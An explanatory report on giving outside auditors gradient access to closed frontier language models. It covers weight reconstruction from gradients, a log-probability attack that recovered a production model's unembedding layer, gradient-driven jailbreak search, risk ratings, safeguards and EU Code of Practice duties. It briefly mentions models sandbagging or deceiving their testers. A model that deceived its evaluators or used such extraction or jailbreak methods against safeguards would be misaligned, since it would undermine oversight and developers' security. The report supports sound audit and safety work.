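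A service that returned all the weight gradients would add little here, because the study is about activations. The developer of a closed model would help more by accepting experiments the way NDIF does. NNsight is open source and runs on private hardware, so an auditor could submit the five steps above as a short script. The developer could then inspect the script, run it on a copy of the model and send back 960 numbers.

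## What gradient access exposes and what rules ask of developers

Running an auditor's script on a copy of a closed model and sending back 960 numbers would be technically simple. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that outside evaluators had tried white-box access on any closed model. Developers mainly worry that gradients might leak details of the model or help people break its safeguards, and that supplying them takes staff and GPUs away from other work. The worry about leaks is sound in theory, but there is little evidence yet that it applies to large language models.

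### How a gradient can reveal weights

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃

The linear model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ has the gradient (2, −3, 0.5) with respect to its inputs, whatever the inputs are. These are all its weights, so a single gradient reveals the whole model, as *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out. Someone who sees only outputs learns one number per query, so they would need a million queries to copy a linear model with a million inputs.

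Milli and colleagues also studied small neural networks with one hidden layer of h units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The gradient of such a network is a sum of the weights of the active units. They proved that the network can be recovered from on the order of h log h gradients, however many inputs it has. Recovering it from outputs instead takes on the order of d × h outputs, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 units and 1,000 inputs, that is roughly 460 gradients or 100,000 outputs, ignoring constant factors.

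A deep model's weights are harder to work out from its gradient, because the gradient multiplies the effects of many layers. If y = a × b × x and the gradient with respect to x is 6, then a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. But the gradient with respect to the intermediate value b × x is a, so anyone who gets both gradients can work out both weights. Real layers are far more complicated, and their gradients change with every prompt, but the example still gives developers a reason to return gradients for one layer rather than all 80.

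Published attacks of this kind are all on much simpler targets. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, including gradients. Thirteen tried to copy a model, and none of those models was a language model. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, ten gradient queries produced a copy as accurate as one made with 1,000 ordinary queries. On a larger image classifier, reaching 81% accuracy still took 2.5 million queries with gradients, compared with 20 million without them.

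Oksuz and colleagues argue that a leak should be measured by how much more an attacker learns with the explanation than without it. This matters for audits because evaluators often already have other kinds of access. In some of the reviewed studies, gradients helped to show whether a record was in the training data, but log-probabilities already give evaluators some evidence of this, so gradients may add little.

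### What log-probabilities revealed about production models

Large language models have leaked weights through a much narrower interface than gradient access. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the unembedding matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They used only log-probabilities and a setting for adjusting token scores, both available to ordinary customers. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that its unembedding matrix would cost under $2,000 to recover. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results.

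The leak was possible because a model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens by multiplying a vector with only a few thousand entries by a matrix. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and the pattern they follow reveals the length of the vector and, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix.

This matrix is a small part of a model. In Llama 65B, one of the open models in the tests, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract weights beyond this layer. Methods that fully copy small networks can't handle attention, normalisation or models of this size. They also rely on making small changes to the input, which tokens don't allow.

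Gradients with respect to the embeddings would remove that last obstacle, because they directly provide what the nudging was meant to estimate. The failure of these methods on ordinary interfaces is therefore weaker evidence that they would fail on a gradient service. The other obstacles, which are probably harder to overcome, would remain.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Such defences can also hurt research. For instance, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise to the scores, which would hide the small differences that steering experiments measure. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for prompt text, which are the easiest way to score a fixed answer.

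### Misuse, staff time and GPU time

Gradients speed up the search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. If the auditor's copy has the same weights as the public product, a prompt found on one may well work on the other. An audit can therefore produce a list of working attacks, which the auditor has to protect. Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about fine-tuning and access to safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. They also note that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack.

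The results of a gradient study can be sensitive too. In some of the image and tabular studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, attackers reconstructed a person's private data from a stolen explanation. It's unclear how well these attacks would work on text. Still, an auditor who tests a model on real users' conversations should store the gradients as carefully as the conversations.

The developer's staff have to build the interface, review its security and answer the auditors' questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. The GPU time used depends mostly on how the developer provides the GPUs. Reserving one eight-GPU machine for four weeks uses 5,376 GPU-hours, and the machine would sit idle while the auditors read their results. A shared queue like NDIF's would use much less, because attribution patching keeps the GPUs busy only briefly.

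### The Royal United Services Institute's risk ratings

The most detailed attempt to rate these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project. The table shows part of its risk matrix.

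| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Breaking safeguards | Accidental exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

The table has no separate row for gradients. The closest row is reading internals, but it also covers reading the weights, and it is rated high for theft because someone could copy the weights directly. A service that computes gradients on the developer's own machines doesn't let users do this, so the rating probably overstates the risk of theft from gradient access.

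In the ratings for breaking safeguards, plain queries score higher than access to internals because most jailbreaks are just prompts. "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, not that it gives the attacker the most power. The lower rating for internals therefore doesn't mean that gradient access makes a model's safeguards safer.

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. That category includes both fine-tuning, which can leave a lasting backdoor, and steering, whose effect ends with the request. A researcher who asks to steer a separate copy should point out this difference, because most of the tampering risk comes from lasting changes to a model that other people use.

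The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings are more useful as a checklist for negotiations than as estimates of how likely a leak is.

### Safeguards and their costs

Most proposals keep the weights on the developer's machines and control what comes out.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Use with closed frontier models |
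| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface on the developer's servers | Engineering and security review | In use for text, log-probabilities and fine-tuning |
| Work at the developer's offices | Travel, supervision and less freedom to use one's own tools | Proposed, based on practice in other industries |
| Secure enclave | Slow for large computations and awkward to run | Proposed |
| Limits on returned values | Less room to explore unexpected results | In use for log-probabilities |
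| Logging | Less privacy for the evaluator's tests | Recommended by Hurel and colleagues |
| Contracts | Negotiation, and no protection against outside hackers | In use |

None of the uses in the last column involved gradients, so nobody has shown publicly that these safeguards work for a backward pass on a closed frontier model.

A secure enclave is hardware that hides code and data even from whoever operates the machine. It could keep the weights from the auditor and the test prompts from the developer. Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves and similar tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

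Limiting how much data each job can return looks like the best fit for gradient studies. For Llama 3.3 70B, the residual-stream gradients at all 80 layers for a 1,000-token text take 1.3 GB. About 107 such texts would take 140 GB, as much as the weights. If each job can return only 4 KB, which is enough for the 960 scores in the Dallas study, sending out 140 GB takes 35 million jobs. This limit holds even if a script tries to hide weights in its results, and it doesn't depend on which attacks anyone has discovered.

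Restricting access to raw gradients makes research less flexible, because a researcher who sees a strange score can't look at the gradient behind it without asking for a larger allowance. One solution is to develop the method on an open-weight model, where nothing needs to be hidden, and run only the finished script on the closed model.

Some cheap security measures matter for every kind of access. Hurel and colleagues find that stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit make all the other risks worse. They recommend hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

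### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's (2025) General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who don't sign can show compliance by other means. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

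Developers who sign the Code must give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", chains of thought and other technical details. They must also provide the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, relevant training data. These duties apply to both in-house and outside evaluators.

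The words "as appropriate" in the Code let a developer argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need gradients. A table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives gradients as an example of adequate access, which makes the duty sound firmer than it is. The developer must also consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions.

An evaluator who wants gradients therefore has to tie them to a specific test. The strongest case is probably a test for sandbagging, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and mentions fine-tuning as one. But the developer can meet that request by running the fine-tuning itself. To get gradients for attribution, the evaluator would have to show that knowing where in the model a behaviour arises would change the assessment of a serious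 risk, such as loss of control.

The Code's guideline is that evaluators should get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The right period also depends on how new the method is, so a team trying a gradient method on a model for the first time has grounds to ask for longer.

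Developers can skip outside evaluation in two situations:

- The model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code.
- The developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

Other parts of the Code make a gradient service more work to set up. Any software interface with access to unreleased weights needs a security review, multi-factor authentication and measures such as output rate limits. Developers must check at least every six months who is authorised to use it. Contractors who could read or change unreleased weights need background checks.

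Logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions is a common safeguard against theft, and Hurel and colleagues recommend it. This conflicts with the Code, which bars developers from undermining an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Developers and evaluators could agree to record only who ran a job, when, and how much data it returned. These records would be enough to enforce a limit on returned values without revealing the test prompts.

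The Commission's power to enforce these rules, including by requesting access to models, was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code gives no right of access to academics who want to study a closed model but aren't appointed evaluators.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make "appropriate" more concrete. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work.

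| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Queries, chains of thought, training checkpoints, versions without safety training | Adds log-probabilities, sampling controls and fine-tuning | Adds activations, gradients and custom loss functions |
| Examples of information | System prompt, list of safety measures | Detailed evaluation methods | Contents of datasets, full internal reports |
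| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach for developers today and describe AL3 as experimental. Placing gradients only at AL3 fits what developers had publicly provided by January 2026. But it is open to dispute as a reading of the Code, which lists gradients alongside logits and chains of thought without ranking them. They acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently.

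The access levels are as unclear about activations as the grey-box and white-box labels are. Charnock and colleagues leave activations out of their list for AL2, while Hurel and colleagues, who use the same three levels, include selected activations at AL2. An agreement should therefore list activations and gradients by name instead of just "AL2 access".

### What outside evaluators have received

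Access in practice has often fallen short of even the lowest level. In 2025, the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other arrangements gave deeper access in particular areas. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards worked. OpenAI also told the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

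Some of the evidence for 2026 comes from comments under *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-year forum post. According to one commenter, METR stated publicly that OpenAI had given it, for pre-release testing, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. According to another comment, Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without the filters that restrict AI research. Both cases concern which version of the model the evaluators could query, and neither involves gradients.

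It is unclear whether any outside evaluator received gradients from a closed frontier model later in 2026. The absence of public reports is only weak evidence that none did, because evaluators don't always disclose their access. A METR employee said in the comments that METR usually describes its access in its report on each model, but that its agreement with the developer determines what it can say at other times.

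Commenters disagreed about whether this discretion is wise. Some argued that publicity would bring developers many similar requests and make them less willing to grant access. Others replied that turning down a request takes almost no effort, while silence hides cases where evaluators lack the access they need. The second view is more convincing, at least for published audits, because readers can't judge a finding that a model has no hidden objective without knowing whether the auditors could fine-tune it, read its activations or run a backward pass.

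### Using models and studying them

*Model access for third-parties* is mainly about a different gap. Its author writes that, as of late June 2026, AI companies' staff could use stronger models than almost anyone outside. The author expects this gap to grow and considers closing it a top priority for outside safety researchers, because AI systems will do more and more of the research.

A forecast in the post illustrates the concern. By February 2029, the best internal models would make software research 84 times as fast, but if outsiders' models were three months behind, they would make it only 9 times as fast. The author warns that these figures probably exaggerate the gap, since outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less. One commenter doubts that companies would hold back their best models, because they need the revenue.

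Another commenter's distinction between using a model and studying one is more relevant to gradient research. People who use a model to speed up their work need the strongest one available, at a reasonable price and with few refusals. People who study a model need to fine-tune it, access its internals and write the start of its answers. The commenter considered the two kinds of access about equally important.

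Better access for using a model doesn't bring better access for studying it, or vice versa. A safety group could get unlimited use of a company's best model and still be unable to find out which layer produced an answer. A slow research copy that returns gradients would be of little use for writing code. The post ranks lack of fine-tuning last among five causes of the gap, which makes sense for people who want to use models, but it belongs near the top for people who want to study them.

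The same commenter was optimistic because, as models become more capable, companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees, so they'll need fine-tuning and research interfaces that are safe even if the user is hostile. Once a company has built such an interface for its staff, opening it to a few outside researchers should add little risk or expense. Outside researchers who want gradients could therefore start by asking which tools the company's interpretability team uses, and whether those tools already run without giving each user the weights.
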